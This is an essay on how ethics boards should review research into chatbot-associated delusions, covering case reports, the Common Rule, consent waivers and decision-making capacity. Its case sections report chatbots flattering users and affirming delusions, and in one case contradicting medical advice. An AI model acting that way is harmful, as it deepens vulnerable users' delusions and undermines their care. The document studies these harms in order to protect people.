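# Research ethics for studying chatbot use among people at risk of psychosis or mania

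## Chatbots, delusions and the job of a research ethics board

Some people who spend long hours talking to an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT come to hold delusions about the chatbot, themselves or the people around them. Psychiatrists began to describe such cases in medical journals in 2025. Researchers now want to study these people's conversations and medical histories, and sometimes to run experiments with them. They normally need permission first from an ethics board, the committee that must approve research on people. It is called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States and a research ethics committee (REC) in Britain. Most of the rules these boards apply grew out of debates about medical trials and psychology experiments. In chatbot research, participants may be ill when they join, or the study could make them ill. The research also uses months of private conversation with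 a machine, a form of evidence that nobody had in mind when those rules took shape.

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. It can involve delusions (beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence), hallucinations (seeing or hearing things that are not there) and disordered thought. Mania is an episode of abnormally raised or irritable mood, with raised energy. People in a manic episode sleep little, have grand ideas and judge risks badly, and a severe episode can become psychotic. "People at risk" here means people who have had an episode of either, who have a mild or early form now, or who score high on a screening measure. In the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, Ragy Girgis, a psychiatrist who studies early psychosis, says the early form of psychosis mostly involves attenuated delusions, which are strange ideas that the person does not yet fully believe.

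### What happens in chatbot-associated delusions

Chatbot-associated delusions are delusions that arise or grow during heavy chatbot use. Unlike "AI psychosis", the term used in newspapers, this term does not imply that the chatbot caused them. Neither is a formal diagnosis. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that published accounts mention delusions far more often than hallucinations or disordered thought.

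*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), by psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, gave the first detailed clinical case. Ms. A was a 26-year-old medical professional who had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit disorder, was prescribed stimulants, and had no history of psychosis or mania. After a "36-hour sleep deficit" on call, she began asking ChatGPT whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years before, had left behind an AI version of himself. She spent another sleepless night pressing it to "unlock" him. ChatGPT's replies included a warning that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but also a list of his traces online, talk of "digital resurrection tools" and, as her conviction grew, the reassurance "You're not crazy." Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and sure that ChatGPT was testing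 her. Antipsychotic medication cleared the delusions, and she went home after seven days. She relapsed three months later, when she was off the antipsychotic, using the stimulant and the chatbot again, and short of sleep after a flight.

Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a man who opened ChatGPT for his son's homework and within three weeks believed he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula. By then he was hardly sleeping or eating. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot backed his delusions and contradicted medical advice. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 185 reports of harm. The most common delusional theme was that the AI was conscious, and two in five reports described a loss of insight,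 meaning that the person could no longer see that anything was wrong.

Most explanations start from sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, trace it to training. Human raters score sample answers, and because people like to hear their own views confirmed, the model drifts towards confirming them. A chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, so a loop can form in which it restates a user's suspicion more confidently and the user returns more convinced. A friend would eventually get tired or annoyed, but a chatbot can keep replying indefinitely, as Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) point out in *Characterizing the spiral*, and each reply can fit the user's history a little more closely. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM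 Chat Logs*, studied the chat logs of 19 users who had reported harm and found sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages.

Dohnány and colleagues tested the loop by running 300 ten-turn conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, one playing a user with some degree of paranoia and the other a chatbot. Paranoia in either side's messages predicted paranoia in the other side's next message. This is decent evidence about the chatbot's half of the loop, although the researchers had instructed the chatbot to adopt one of six personas, some of which reinforced paranoia. It is weak evidence about the human half, because a model played the user.

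### Symptom, cause or aggravating factor

The pattern is compatible with three different relations between the chatbot and the illness, which Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident who worked on Ms. A's case, described to López González in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Heavy chatbot use may be a symptom. Sarma has a patient who takes a great many showers when becoming manic, and nobody thinks the showers cause the mania. The chatbot may instead be a cause, triggering psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, as sleep loss and some drugs can. Or it may aggravate an illness the person was going to develop anyway, by bringing it on sooner or making it worse.

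Ms. A's case supports all three explanations to some degree. Her logs show the chatbot encouraging the delusion as it formed, and Pierre and colleagues concluded that it had contributed. But she had also gone without sleep, took a stimulant and described herself as prone to magical thinking. The delusions of her second admission arose largely without ChatGPT's encouragement, which fits the symptom explanation better. Larger collections of cases suggest that chatbots aggravate symptoms, but don't prove it. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) judged from clinicians' notes that chatbots had worsened existing symptoms in 18 of 28 cases and set off new ones in 3. Sarma now thinks a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis or mania in someone with no underlying vulnerability, though he said in UCSF Magazine's *Can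 AI Cause Psychosis?* that nobody knows for sure.

The commentary *AI psychosis is not a new threat* takes a more sceptical position. It argues that people with psychosis have always built the technology of the day into their delusions, so chatbots may simply be taking the place that radio and television used to hold, though it acknowledges that films and books do not converse. The three relations can also hold at once. Olisaeloka and colleagues think it plausible that early symptoms drive people to the chatbot and that the chatbot then deepens the symptoms. In that case, there is no clear answer to which came first, even for a single patient.

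Whether chatbot use is a symptom, a cause or an aggravating factor matters because each calls for a different response. If it is a symptom, doctors can use it as a warning sign, but taking the chatbot away will not treat the illness. If it is a cause, the product is at fault and needs to be changed for all of its hundreds of millions of users. If it aggravates illness, the people at risk need protection, and someone has to work out how to find them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, estimates that about seven in every 10,000 weekly users write messages that may point to a psychotic or manic emergency, which Augustin and colleagues put at half a million people. That figure doesn't show which possibility is right, since many of ChatGPT's 800 million users would have fallen ill whatever they did online.

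Case reports and donated logs come from people who became ill, and they can't show what would have happened to those people without the chatbot. Testing whether the chatbot contributed requires a comparison, and the cleanest is an experiment that randomly assigns people to different chatbots. If vulnerability matters as much as clinicians suspect, healthy volunteers might never show the effect, so the experiment would need people at risk, who are also the people it could hurt. Dohnány and colleagues call for "controlled, ethically approved patient studies" to check how chatbots behave, and an ethics board has to decide which of these studies to approve.

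### The principles a board works from

The three principles behind American ethics review come from the Belmont Report (1979), written by a national commission that Congress set up in 1974. The commissioners had recent abuses in mind, including the Tuskegee study, in which researchers withheld effective treatment from poor Black men with syphilis to watch the disease run its course.

Respect for persons requires researchers to let people decide for themselves and to protect those whose ability to decide is reduced. For someone with an episodic illness, the balance between these demands shifts from month to month. The Belmont Report states that any judgement that a person lacks autonomy needs periodic re-examination.

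Beneficence means doing no harm, maximizing possible benefits and minimizing possible harms. The commissioners recognized that avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful, which may expose people to that harm. An experiment that had people at risk of psychosis or mania talk to a sycophantic chatbot would be a clear example of this problem.

Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. The commissioners warned against recruiting the very sick or the institutionalised simply because they are easy to reach. Where a study carries risk and offers no treatment, they wanted less burdened groups to be recruited first, except when the research directly concerns the burdened group's own condition. Research on chatbot-associated delusions appears to fit that exception, but the commissioners also wanted boards to determine whether a study needs human subjects at all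 and to require a justification for involving vulnerable ones. Researchers who propose to expose at-risk people to a chatbot therefore have to explain why healthy volunteers, existing chat logs or simulated users would not be enough.

### What the Common Rule requires

The Common Rule is the US federal regulation on research with human subjects. It covers research that a federal department conducts, funds or otherwise regulates, and it turns the Belmont principles into conditions. These stand in section 46.111 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Criteria for IRB approval of research* (2020), and a board must find that a study meets every one that applies:

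- Risks are as low as sound design allows. Where possible, researchers use procedures that participants are going through anyway for diagnosis or treatment, such as questions that a clinic already asks about chatbot use.
- The remaining risks are reasonable in relation to any benefit for participants and to the importance of the knowledge. Boards count "only those risks and benefits that may result from the research", in the wording that the Social Security Administration shares in its own *Criteria for IRB approval of research*. Hours that a participant would spend with a chatbot regardless fall outside the sum. Hours that the researchers assign fall inside it.
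- The selection of participants is fair.
- Participants, or someone with legal authority to act for them, give informed consent, and the researchers document it. A board can grant a waiver of consent, which is permission to use people's data without asking them, but only under set conditions.
- Where appropriate, the researchers monitor the data as they come in, to catch harm to participants early.
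- Where appropriate, there is adequate protection for privacy and for the confidentiality of the data.
- The study has additional safeguards if some participants are likely to be vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, for example because of impaired decision-making capacity. Capacity is the ability to understand, appreciate, reason about and express one particular decision at one particular time.

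The wording of the last condition has changed in a way that suits this research. The Food and Drug Administration's parallel rule, in the version reproduced in FindLaw's *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, still lists "mentally disabled persons" as vulnerable. The current Common Rule instead lists people with impaired decision-making capacity. A woman who had one psychotic episode two years ago and has been well since arguably fits the old label, but she fits the new one only if something is impairing her judgement now.

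Review and consent requirements also depend on whether a study poses more than minimal risk. The *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), published by the US Department of Health and Human Services, defines minimal risk as a probability and magnitude of expected harm or discomfort no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. If a study poses no more than minimal risk, one or two experienced board members can often review it without the full board, and consent can sometimes be waived. Some institutions go further, such as the University of Nevada, Reno, whose *DHHS Regulations* page allows it to adapt the approval criteria themselves for minimal-risk studies with no federal connection.

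The definition of minimal risk is hard to apply to chatbots because it does not specify whose daily life is the standard. It cannot be the participant's own, because another hour adds almost nothing for someone who already spends six hours a night with a chatbot, and researchers could then do more to people the more entangled they were. The general public's daily life is not obviously a better standard, since an hour with a chatbot is now about as ordinary as an hour of television. The sensible course is to estimate the harm for the people who will actually enrol and compare it with the everyday risks of healthy people. But the board would then need to know how likely an hour of conversation is to harm a person at risk, which no one knows and which is roughly what the study would be trying to find out.

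Research ethics committees in the United Kingdom weigh much the same considerations. The Health Research Authority and its counterparts in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run the committees that review research on National Health Service patients, and universities have their own committees.

### The kinds of study

Boards can expect six kinds of study, which researchers often combine. Sarma's group at UCSF, for instance, invites psychiatric patients to send in their chatbot logs and compares them with the clinic's information about their mental health. Research on people can also overlap with research on software. *DelusionEval* (2026), for example, tests chatbots on real users' past conversations.

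| Study type | What researchers do to the participant | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Donated logs | Ask people to hand over saved conversations, then read and classify the messages, often with the help of an AI model | The text gives away who the donor is, or exposes relatives who never agreed; a reader comes across a suicide plan; the donor was too ill to judge what they were sharing |
| Interviews | Ask the person, or a relative, to go back over what happened | Retelling brings back the distress or the delusion; the person takes the interviewer's interest as confirmation of the belief |
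| Surveys | Put a fixed set of questions, usually online | A respondent is in crisis and nobody notices |
| Medical records | Search notes that clinicians have already written, often without asking the patient | A leak exposes a psychiatric diagnosis; patients never learn of a use they would have refused |
| Experiments | Have people talk to a chatbot that the researchers chose or altered, and measure beliefs, mood or sleep | The conversation brings on or worsens symptoms; a participant goes home with a false belief |
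| Simulated users | Nothing directly: a script or an AI model plays the user | The findings fail to hold for real people; personas that researchers build from real logs carry private details with them |

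## Which studies a board has to review

An ethics board does not review every study of chatbot-associated delusions. In the United States, the board's staff follow the Common Rule and first determine whether the project is research, whether it involves a living human subject, and whether any existing information it uses is private and identifiable. If the Common Rule covers the project, they check whether it is exempt. If it isn't, the study goes to one reviewer or to the full board, which can sometimes waive consent. Staff first consider danger to participants when they check for exemptions, so they can rule a project out before anyone has asked whether it might hurt someone.

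Federal agencies rewrote the Common Rule in 2017 and amended it in 2018, four years before ChatGPT appeared. The Department of Health and Human Services issued a further rule in 2024 that made no substantive amendments (HHS, 2024). The same sections were still in place in the government's online edition in June 2026 (eCFR, *Basic HHS Policy for Protection of Human Research Subjects*).

### What counts as research

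HHS defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A report on a single patient, such as the one Pierre and colleagues wrote using Ms. A's chat logs, may not fit that definition. Any case report aims to teach other doctors something, but many American institutions treat a single case as an account of a patient and don't require review. The patient is then protected by medical privacy law and by journals, which usually require consent. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, wants clinicians to write up more such cases, and in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* he too expects them to get the patient's consent.

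The rule also leaves out journalism, biography and oral history that "focus directly on the specific individuals" they describe. This exclusion depends on the purpose of the work, not on how publication affects the person. A reporter can therefore read a man's whole chat log, interview his former wife and print his name without board review, while a psychologist who asks nineteen people for their logs and publishes only percentages needs approval.

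Public health surveillance is also outside the definition, provided that a public health authority conducts, requests or authorizes it. The rule's examples include watching for "increases in injuries from using consumer products". If a state health department decided that delusions after heavy chatbot use were an injury of this kind, it could collect accounts from families across the state without board review. Morrin and colleagues did something close to this when they analysed 185 reports of harm, and they describe their findings as preliminary signal detection, a surveillance term. But the reports came from a support group, which is not a public health authority. Whether the same questions to the same families need review would therefore depend on who sends them.

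These requirements apply only to research subject to the Common Rule, which may not cover a chatbot company's self-funded studies of its own users.

### Living people and dead ones

A "living individual" becomes a human subject when researchers get information through contact with the person or use identifiable private information about them.

Suppose a young man dies by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot, and his parents give the log to a research team. Because he is dead, he is not a human subject, and the team could study what he wrote under his full name without any review on his behalf. But the log probably contains private facts about his girlfriend, his therapist and his parents, who are alive. If the researchers can identify them, they are human subjects and the rule applies to the log, though the review would protect only them and not him.

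One argument for this is that the dead cannot suffer distress or lose a job, the harms that boards mostly guard against. Another is that they cannot donate their logs, so a strict consent requirement would keep researchers from studying the worst outcomes, which are the ones most worth preventing. But the young man may have told the chatbot things because he did not want his parents to know them. Even though they have his laptop, he might not have wanted strangers to read his logs.

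The American medical privacy law HIPAA protects a patient's records for 50 years after death, but it applies to hospitals and insurers, not to relatives who share the person's chat logs. In Britain, data protection law covers only the living, although a doctor's duty of confidentiality continues after the patient dies. The reasonable course is for researchers to take such logs to a board anyway, and for the board to ask the family what the person would have wanted, which may differ from what the family wants. The team should also leave out intimate details that the findings don't need, as it would for a living donor.

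### Private and identifiable

When researchers have no contact with the people they study, the need for review depends on whether the information is private and identifiable. The rule counts information as private if it concerns behaviour in a setting where a person can reasonably expect "that no observation or recording is taking place". Chat logs fit this badly, since users can scroll back and see that the company has kept the conversation. They fit better under the other half of the definition, which covers information that someone has given for a specific purpose and reasonably expects will not become public. The rule's example is a medical record, and a conversation with a chatbot about whether the neighbours are spying seems similar enough to count.

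Information is identifiable if the investigator knows whose it is or could readily find out. Whether anyone else could identify the person doesn't matter. De-identified data, from which someone has removed names and other identifying details, can therefore need no review at all when researchers receive them from a third party. Yet a chat log can run to hundreds of pages about one man's divorce, his failing business and the equation he thinks will save it, and his sister would recognize him after a paragraph even if the researcher had no idea who he was.

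The drafters knew the test could become outdated, so they required the agencies to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" within a year and at least every four years afterwards, with experts in re-identification. How well removing details works on chat logs, and how easily AI tools can undo it, are questions about storing and sharing the logs. The decision about review depends on whether the researcher can readily work out who wrote the text, so a study can count as "de-identified" even if the text remains very revealing.

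### The 185 reports from the Human Line Project

The study by Morrin and colleagues at King's College London runs into most of these difficulties. The Human Line Project, a support group in Montreal, collected the reports through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. After the researchers discarded duplicates and empty answers, 95 reports remained from people writing about themselves and 90 from people writing about somebody else. Those writing about somebody else included 40 first-degree relatives, 27 partners, 8 friends and 3 former partners. The support group removed identifying details and sent the reports, without contact information, to King's under a data-sharing agreement. The college's research ethics committee approved the study.

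An American university might have decided that the study needed no approval. The researchers had no contact with the people who wrote in, and if they could not readily identify them, the study had no human subjects. But Etienne Brisson, who runs the Human Line Project, is also an author of the paper, and the form for second-hand reports began with a box for a name. An American board would have to decide whether he counts as an investigator, because his organisation may be able to match a report to a person even if the raters in London cannot.

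It is also unclear how thoroughly identifiers were removed. The paper's abstract mentions removing only direct identifiers, such as names, while its methods section adds indirect ones, which are details that can identify someone in combination. Yet the raters could still record ages, continents, arrests, divorces and lost custody of children from the reports they received. Morrin and colleagues have rightly kept the free-text answers closed to protect privacy, which suggests that they don't regard the text as anonymous in any strong sense.

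Morrin and colleagues call the reports a "non-research dataset" and do not describe in their methods section what the form told people about later use. That information affects what the researchers could fairly do. People who fill in a support group's form may want help or want the harm on record, and many would be glad to have psychiatrists read their account. If the form mentioned research, filling it in was a kind of permission. If it did not, the support group could have written to anyone who had left contact details and let them opt out before sharing the reports, which nobody at King's could do afterwards. A board can check what the form said by asking for the version that people filled in.

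Thirteen reports were about someone under 18, and in twelve of them that person made the report. If American researchers had asked these teenagers the same questions directly, the study would have needed full or expedited review, because the exemption for surveys does not cover surveys of children. It would ordinarily also have needed a parent's permission. No one had to consider these requirements because a support group ran the form and removed the names.

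The people whom relatives described had the least say of anyone. None of the thirteen items on the second-hand form was about whether the affected person knew of the report or agreed to it. These people were also the most likely to dispute it, since raters found a loss of insight in 60% of the second-hand reports and 22% of the first-hand ones. All 11 divorces and all 5 cases of lost custody came from second-hand reports, and one side's account of a custody dispute is not neutral evidence. Morrin and colleagues meet the minimum obligation to the people described by presenting the two kinds of report separately and saying that they could not verify either.

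Requiring each affected person's consent would be a mistake, because it would exclude all four people who had died by suicide and many who were still ill (24 of the 30 reports of continuing symptoms were second-hand). It would be better for the form to include questions on whether the person is alive, whether they know about the report, and whether the researchers could approach them once they are well. Researchers should also avoid quoting a relative's account in a way that would let the person recognise themselves in a journal, described as deluded by someone they live with.

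### Posts and court records that anyone can read

People write about these experiences on public forums, and the Common Rule gives those posts almost no protection. Information that someone has posted publicly is hard to call private. If it does count as private, secondary research (research on information that already exists for some other reason) is still exempt when the information is "publicly available", even if the post carries the author's name.

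Under the rule, it doesn't matter who made the information public or what state of mind they were in. People in a manic episode may post things they would otherwise keep private. A man who announces that his chatbot has woken up may delete the post a month later, when he has recovered and is embarrassed by it, but a researcher who has already copied it can keep the copy. A wife who posts her husband's log to ask strangers for advice has also made it public. Writing to the man to ask permission counts as contact, and may bring the study under a review that copying without asking would have avoided.

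Court records raise a similar problem. Lawsuits over chatbot harm have made private conversations public, in complaints that quote passages chosen to win a case. Judgments in custody or commitment hearings describe people who often did not choose to be in court. A law professor who analyses one such judgment is doing legal research on specific individuals, which the rule does not count as research, so no board reviews it. A team that codes a hundred judgments for delusional themes is doing research under the rule, but the exemption for public information will usually keep that project from board review too.

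Researchers still have obligations when a board doesn't have to review their study. They can paraphrase posts, because searching for a quoted sentence can lead to its author. They can leave out names even if a court has published them, and check before publication whether the author of a post has since deleted it. These steps take little effort, but I expect few boards to require them, because few will see the studies.

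### Surveys and "benign" experiments

A second exemption covers surveys and interviews with adults. A study qualifies if the researchers record answers without identifying participants, or if disclosure could not reasonably be expected to damage a participant's legal position, finances, job prospects, education or reputation. If the answers are both identifiable and sensitive, the study can still qualify after a limited review, in which a board member checks only the arrangements for privacy and confidentiality.

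These conditions all concern the disclosure of participants' information, not how the questions might affect the people answering them. An anonymous online questionnaire on paranoia, voices and suicidal thoughts therefore qualifies easily for exemption, even though its anonymity means that nobody can help a respondent in crisis. Surveys in this area already exist, including Buck and Maheux's (2026) on psychosis risk and chatbot use. An hour-long interview about a person's own psychotic episode could also be exempt, without anyone on the board having considered how the interviewer should respond if the participant becomes distressed. Institutions can be stricter than the rule, and they should be for interviews with people who have recently been psychotic.

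A separate exemption covers experiments that use "benign behavioral interventions". The participants must be adults who agree in advance, and the intervention must be brief, harmless, painless and not physically invasive. It must also be unlikely to have a lasting adverse effect, and the researchers must have no reason to think participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. The rule's examples are playing an online game, solving puzzles under various noise conditions, and dividing a small sum of money with someone else.

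A federal advisory committee discussed further cases in recommendations that HHS (2017) published. In one, business students browse either a social network or a news site and then attempt an unsolvable word puzzle. The committee considered this study exempt. In another, students use a simulated dating app on which a member of the research team always rejects them. The committee said this study would not be exempt because many students would feel shame and humiliation, even after learning that the rejection was staged.

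Another study might have adults talk to a chatbot for forty minutes and then fill in a questionnaire about their beliefs. Half of them would talk to a version that agrees with whatever they say. On paper this looks like the browsing study, and a hurried office might treat it the same way. The exemption allows the researchers to withhold something about the study's purpose if they tell participants in advance that they are doing so. But a puzzle is the same for everyone and researchers can show it to a board, while a chatbot's replies depend on what the participant brings to the conversation. Someone who arrives with a suspicion about a colleague gets a conversation about the colleague, and the researchers can't know beforehand whether the intervention will be harmless for that person.

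The exemption also does not require researchers to find out who is vulnerable. The committee did say that researchers should judge offence and embarrassment for the population they recruit, and researchers who set out to recruit people at risk could not honestly call a sycophantic chatbot harmless. A study of the general public will include some people at risk without the researchers knowing. If participants resembled ChatGPT's users, and OpenAI's estimate of seven in 10,000 were right, a sample of 2,000 would include one or two people already showing signs of psychosis or mania in a given week.

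Requiring exempt studies to be brief is an odd safeguard for chatbot research. The committee interpreted "brief" as a few minutes to a few hours on a single day, so it considered playing music nightly to nursing home residents for two weeks benign but too long. A month of daily chatbot conversations would also be too long. However, the typical harm seems to build up slowly. Morrin and colleagues found a median of 12 months of chatbot use among the reports that included a duration. A single session may qualify for exemption because it is so unlike the exposure that worries clinicians, and for the same reason they could learn little from a reassuring result. A short exposure isn't clearly safe either, since Ms. A's delusions took hold within a couple of sleepless nights.

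Under the exemption, researchers may collect data only through what participants say or type, or by observing and recording them. The committee ruled out wearable devices such as a Fitbit. Sleep loss is an early sign of mania, so a careful team might want participants to wear a sleep tracker, but the study would then lose its exemption. Losing the exemption would be good for the participants, but the rule gives teams a perverse incentive to leave the tracker out.

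### Lighter review and waived consent

A board has to review any study that the rule covers and does not exempt. A study qualifies for a lighter, "expedited" review by an experienced member if it poses no more than minimal risk and falls into a category on a federal list, which includes much survey, interview and records research. The reviewer can approve the study or require changes, but only a meeting of the board can reject it. The rule favours expedited review, so a reviewer who thinks a listed study poses more than minimal risk has to record the reasons.

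Expedited studies are also exempt from annual review unless the board decides otherwise. That is sensible for a single questionnaire, but not for a project that collects logs over two years from people with a relapsing illness, because their condition will change even if the protocol does not. The board can keep such a study under annual review. It can also invite outside experts, who advise but don't vote. Most boards will need at least one person who has treated psychosis and another who knows how a chatbot behaves in a long conversation.

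A board can waive consent if it finds that the study poses no more than minimal risk and that researchers "could not practicably" carry it out without the waiver. If the study uses identifiable information, the board must also find that they could not practicably do it without the identifiers. The waiver must not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare, and participants must receive relevant information afterwards where appropriate.

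Bergson and colleagues worked under a waiver of this kind at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), clinicians there had noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI. The researchers searched the progress notes of 215,712 mental health patients from December 2022 to April 2026 for AI-related words. They kept patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder and read the notes by hand, which left 73 people. Seventeen had used a chatbot for neutral purposes such as finding recipes, and 28 had delusions involving AI but no recorded chatbot use. For the other 28, the notes indicated that chatbot use had worsened the psychosis. Seventeen of these 28 were in their first psychotic episode, a much higher share than in either of the other groups.

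The 28 patients are 0.013% of the total, which is probably an underestimate because it includes only people whose clinicians asked or heard about their chatbot use and recorded it. Bergson and colleagues say the figure converges with OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% of weekly users, but the two numbers measure different things, and I don't think either is evidence for the other. The finding about first episodes is more useful. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages are eager for answers about what is happening to them, which would explain why they turn to a chatbot. An equally possible explanation is that clinicians take a fuller history when a patient first presents with psychosis.

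In the earlier Danish study, which has a similar design, Østergaard's group searched the notes of the Psychiatric Services of the Central Denmark Region for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". The search covered more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients from September 2022 to June 2025, according to PsyPost's *New research links use of ChatGPT to worsened psychiatric symptoms*. Chatbot use seemed to have harmed the mental health of 38 patients, most often through delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. That is about 0.07% of patients, five times the Vanderbilt rate, but the Danish count includes every kind of harm and the Vanderbilt count includes only psychosis.

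The rules for using patient records in research without consent differ by country. Danish law generally allows a region to open patient records to researchers without asking the patients, and studies that use only records do not need an ethics committee's approval. In England and Wales, researchers who want confidential patient records without consent apply to the Health Research Authority, which takes advice from a specialist group on confidentiality. An American hospital has another option besides a waiver, because the Common Rule exempts research on health information whose use HIPAA already regulates. The hospital must still meet HIPAA's own conditions for using the records without the patient's permission.

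The Vanderbilt waiver is easier to justify for the keyword search than for the close reading of records that followed. The researchers could not have asked 215,712 people for permission to run the search, but they could have phoned the 73 patients whose records they read to judge whether each was in a first episode. The strongest argument for waiving consent there too is that patients who were still unwell would have been the hardest to reach and the most likely to refuse, so the study would have lost the patients it was about. Asking could also do harm, because a man who believes that an AI is watching him may be frightened to hear that researchers have searched his notes for mentions of AI.

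On balance the waiver seems right to me, with two reservations. The published table covers 28 patients from one hospital and has several cells containing a single patient, and a board could have asked the researchers to merge those cells. Bergson and colleagues also recommend that psychiatrists routinely ask patients about AI use. That is good clinical advice, but it means that far more of the answers patients give to get treatment will become research data. Clinics should notify patients of this and let them opt out.

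Some hospitals ask patients in advance for broad consent, a general permission to store their information and use it in future studies. Under the Common Rule, if a patient refuses, a board cannot waive consent for research on that patient's identifiable information, even if the patient was acutely paranoid when they refused. This restriction doesn't apply to patients who were never asked, so a hospital that doesn't seek broad consent can request a waiver for all its patients at once.

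## Who can consent during or after psychosis or mania

A waiver of consent helps with records that a hospital already holds, but researchers who need saved conversations, an interview or an hour at a keyboard from a participant must get that person's consent. The consent is valid only if the participant has decision-making capacity. The law presumes that adults have this capacity, and a diagnosis does not overturn the presumption. In *Research Involving Adults With Impaired Decision-Making Capacity*, a talk from the bioethics department of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Kim treats psychotic illness as a risk factor for incapacity and directs assessors to the abilities that the decision requires. The level of ability required depends on the stakes, so a board can accept a weaker understanding of a ten-minute survey than of a drug trial.

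Capacity is judged for one decision at one time, so the same patient can have it for some decisions and lack it for others. Shah and Morrin describe a man who had taken psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine and then slept about five hours in six nights. Doctors judged that he lacked capacity to consent to admission, because he saw little wrong with himself beyond insomnia, and they detained him. On the ward he agreed to take olanzapine, an antipsychotic he had refused in the emergency department partly on ChatGPT's advice. His care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT", which Shah and Morrin defend because he lacked capacity to decide about using the chatbot. They accept that the ban limited his right to receive information under the European Convention on Human Rights, but justify it as a targeted, temporary measure that staff kept under review. Weeks later, in a private hospital, he stopped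 the olanzapine against medical advice. Clinicians there judged that he had capacity to refuse it, although he had arrived mildly manic and with poor insight.

Someone who cannot weigh the decision to use ChatGPT cannot validly consent to a study that involves talking to it, though they may well be able to decide whether a researcher can ask about their sleep. Patients' confidence in their own judgement is a poor guide to whether they can consent. One patient recalled, in an account he wrote for Shah and Morrin after recovering, that during his episode he believed he "was thinking more clearly than ever".

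### The four abilities

American assessors usually divide capacity into four abilities. The standard test of these abilities is the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research (MacCAT-CR), an interview that takes 20 to 30 minutes. The interviewer explains the particular study and asks 21 questions about it, each worth up to two points (*Decision-making capacity for research participation among addicted people*).

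- **Understanding** (13 questions, 26 points) is a grasp of the facts. The interviewer asks the person to say in their own words what the study is for, what will happen in it, and what the risks and benefits are.
- **Appreciation** (three questions, 6 points) is seeing how those facts apply to oneself. The interviewer asks whether the person believes the researchers invited them mainly for their own benefit, whether they believe that taking part could turn out worse for them than ordinary care, and what they believe would happen if they dropped out. Each time, the interviewer also asks why they believe it.
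- **Reasoning** (four questions, 8 points) is working from the facts to a decision. The interviewer asks how taking part compares with staying out and how it might affect everyday life, and checks whether the final choice fits the reasons.
- **Expressing a choice** (one question, 2 points) is simply being able to answer, after the discussion, whether one wants to take part.

The tool has no pass mark (Sugawara, Yasui-Furukori and Sumiyoshi, 2019, *Competence to Consent and Its Relationship With Cognitive Function*). An assessor still has to decide, with the help of the scores, whether someone can consent.

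England and Wales use a different list. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. Assessors must first give all practicable help, and an unwise decision does not by itself prove incapacity. Appreciation is not on this list, so Beckett and Chaplin (2006), in *Capacity to consent to treatment in patients with acute mania*, dropped a separate test of whether patients believed the information applied to them. In practice the difference is small, because a person who cannot believe a fact can hardly weigh it, and assessors can address the problem under "use or weigh". But an assessment limited to understanding and memory would miss the problem.

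### How many people can consent

Spencer, Gergel and colleagues (2018), in *Unwell in hospital but not incapable*, interviewed 84 patients with schizophrenia or a related psychosis on eight London wards. Three-quarters were detained compulsorily. The researchers assessed each patient's capacity to decide whether to give samples and medical data to a biobank, and whether to accept admission and treatment. They found that 51% had capacity to decide about the biobank and 31% had capacity to decide about treatment. Eighteen patients could make the research decision but not the treatment decision, and three could do the reverse.

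Different symptoms predicted the two kinds of incapacity. The strongest predictor of lacking capacity for research was thought disorder, in which a person's ideas are poorly connected. Each standard deviation increase in thought disorder multiplied the odds of incapacity by 5.7. Poor short-term memory was also a predictor, but hallucinations were not. For treatment, the strongest predictor was poor insight, which multiplied the odds by 26. The confidence interval ran from about 4 to 193, so the size of that effect is very uncertain. Three patients could decide about treatment but not research. Two of them had thought disorder that kept them from understanding the biobank, which was new to them, whereas they already knew about their own treatment.

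The 51% figure applies to people willing to talk to a researcher. Spencer and colleagues could not approach many other patients because of a risk of violence or sexual disinhibition. They argue that these exclusions matter little because a board needs to know about the people who would volunteer. That seems right for research on a ward. The argument is less reassuring for an online study, where nobody screens out the most disturbed volunteers.

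*Testing decision-making competency of schizophrenia participants in clinical trials* (Hostiuc, Rusu and colleagues, 2018) pooled 13 studies that used the MacCAT-CR. People with schizophrenia scored lower than people without mental illness by 4.4 points on understanding, 1.2 on appreciation and 1.3 on reasoning. The difference on expressing a choice was only 0.05 of a point, so a researcher can learn almost nothing about capacity from a clear "yes". Three of the studies also tried enhanced consent procedures, such as multimedia explanations. These reduced the gap to 2.7 points on understanding and about half a point on appreciation, but did not reliably improve reasoning. Hostiuc and colleagues conclude that clinicians should regard patients as competent unless they find very severe changes on examination. That is a fair starting presumption, but the scores behind it come largely from stable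 patients considering drug trials, many of them hypothetical.

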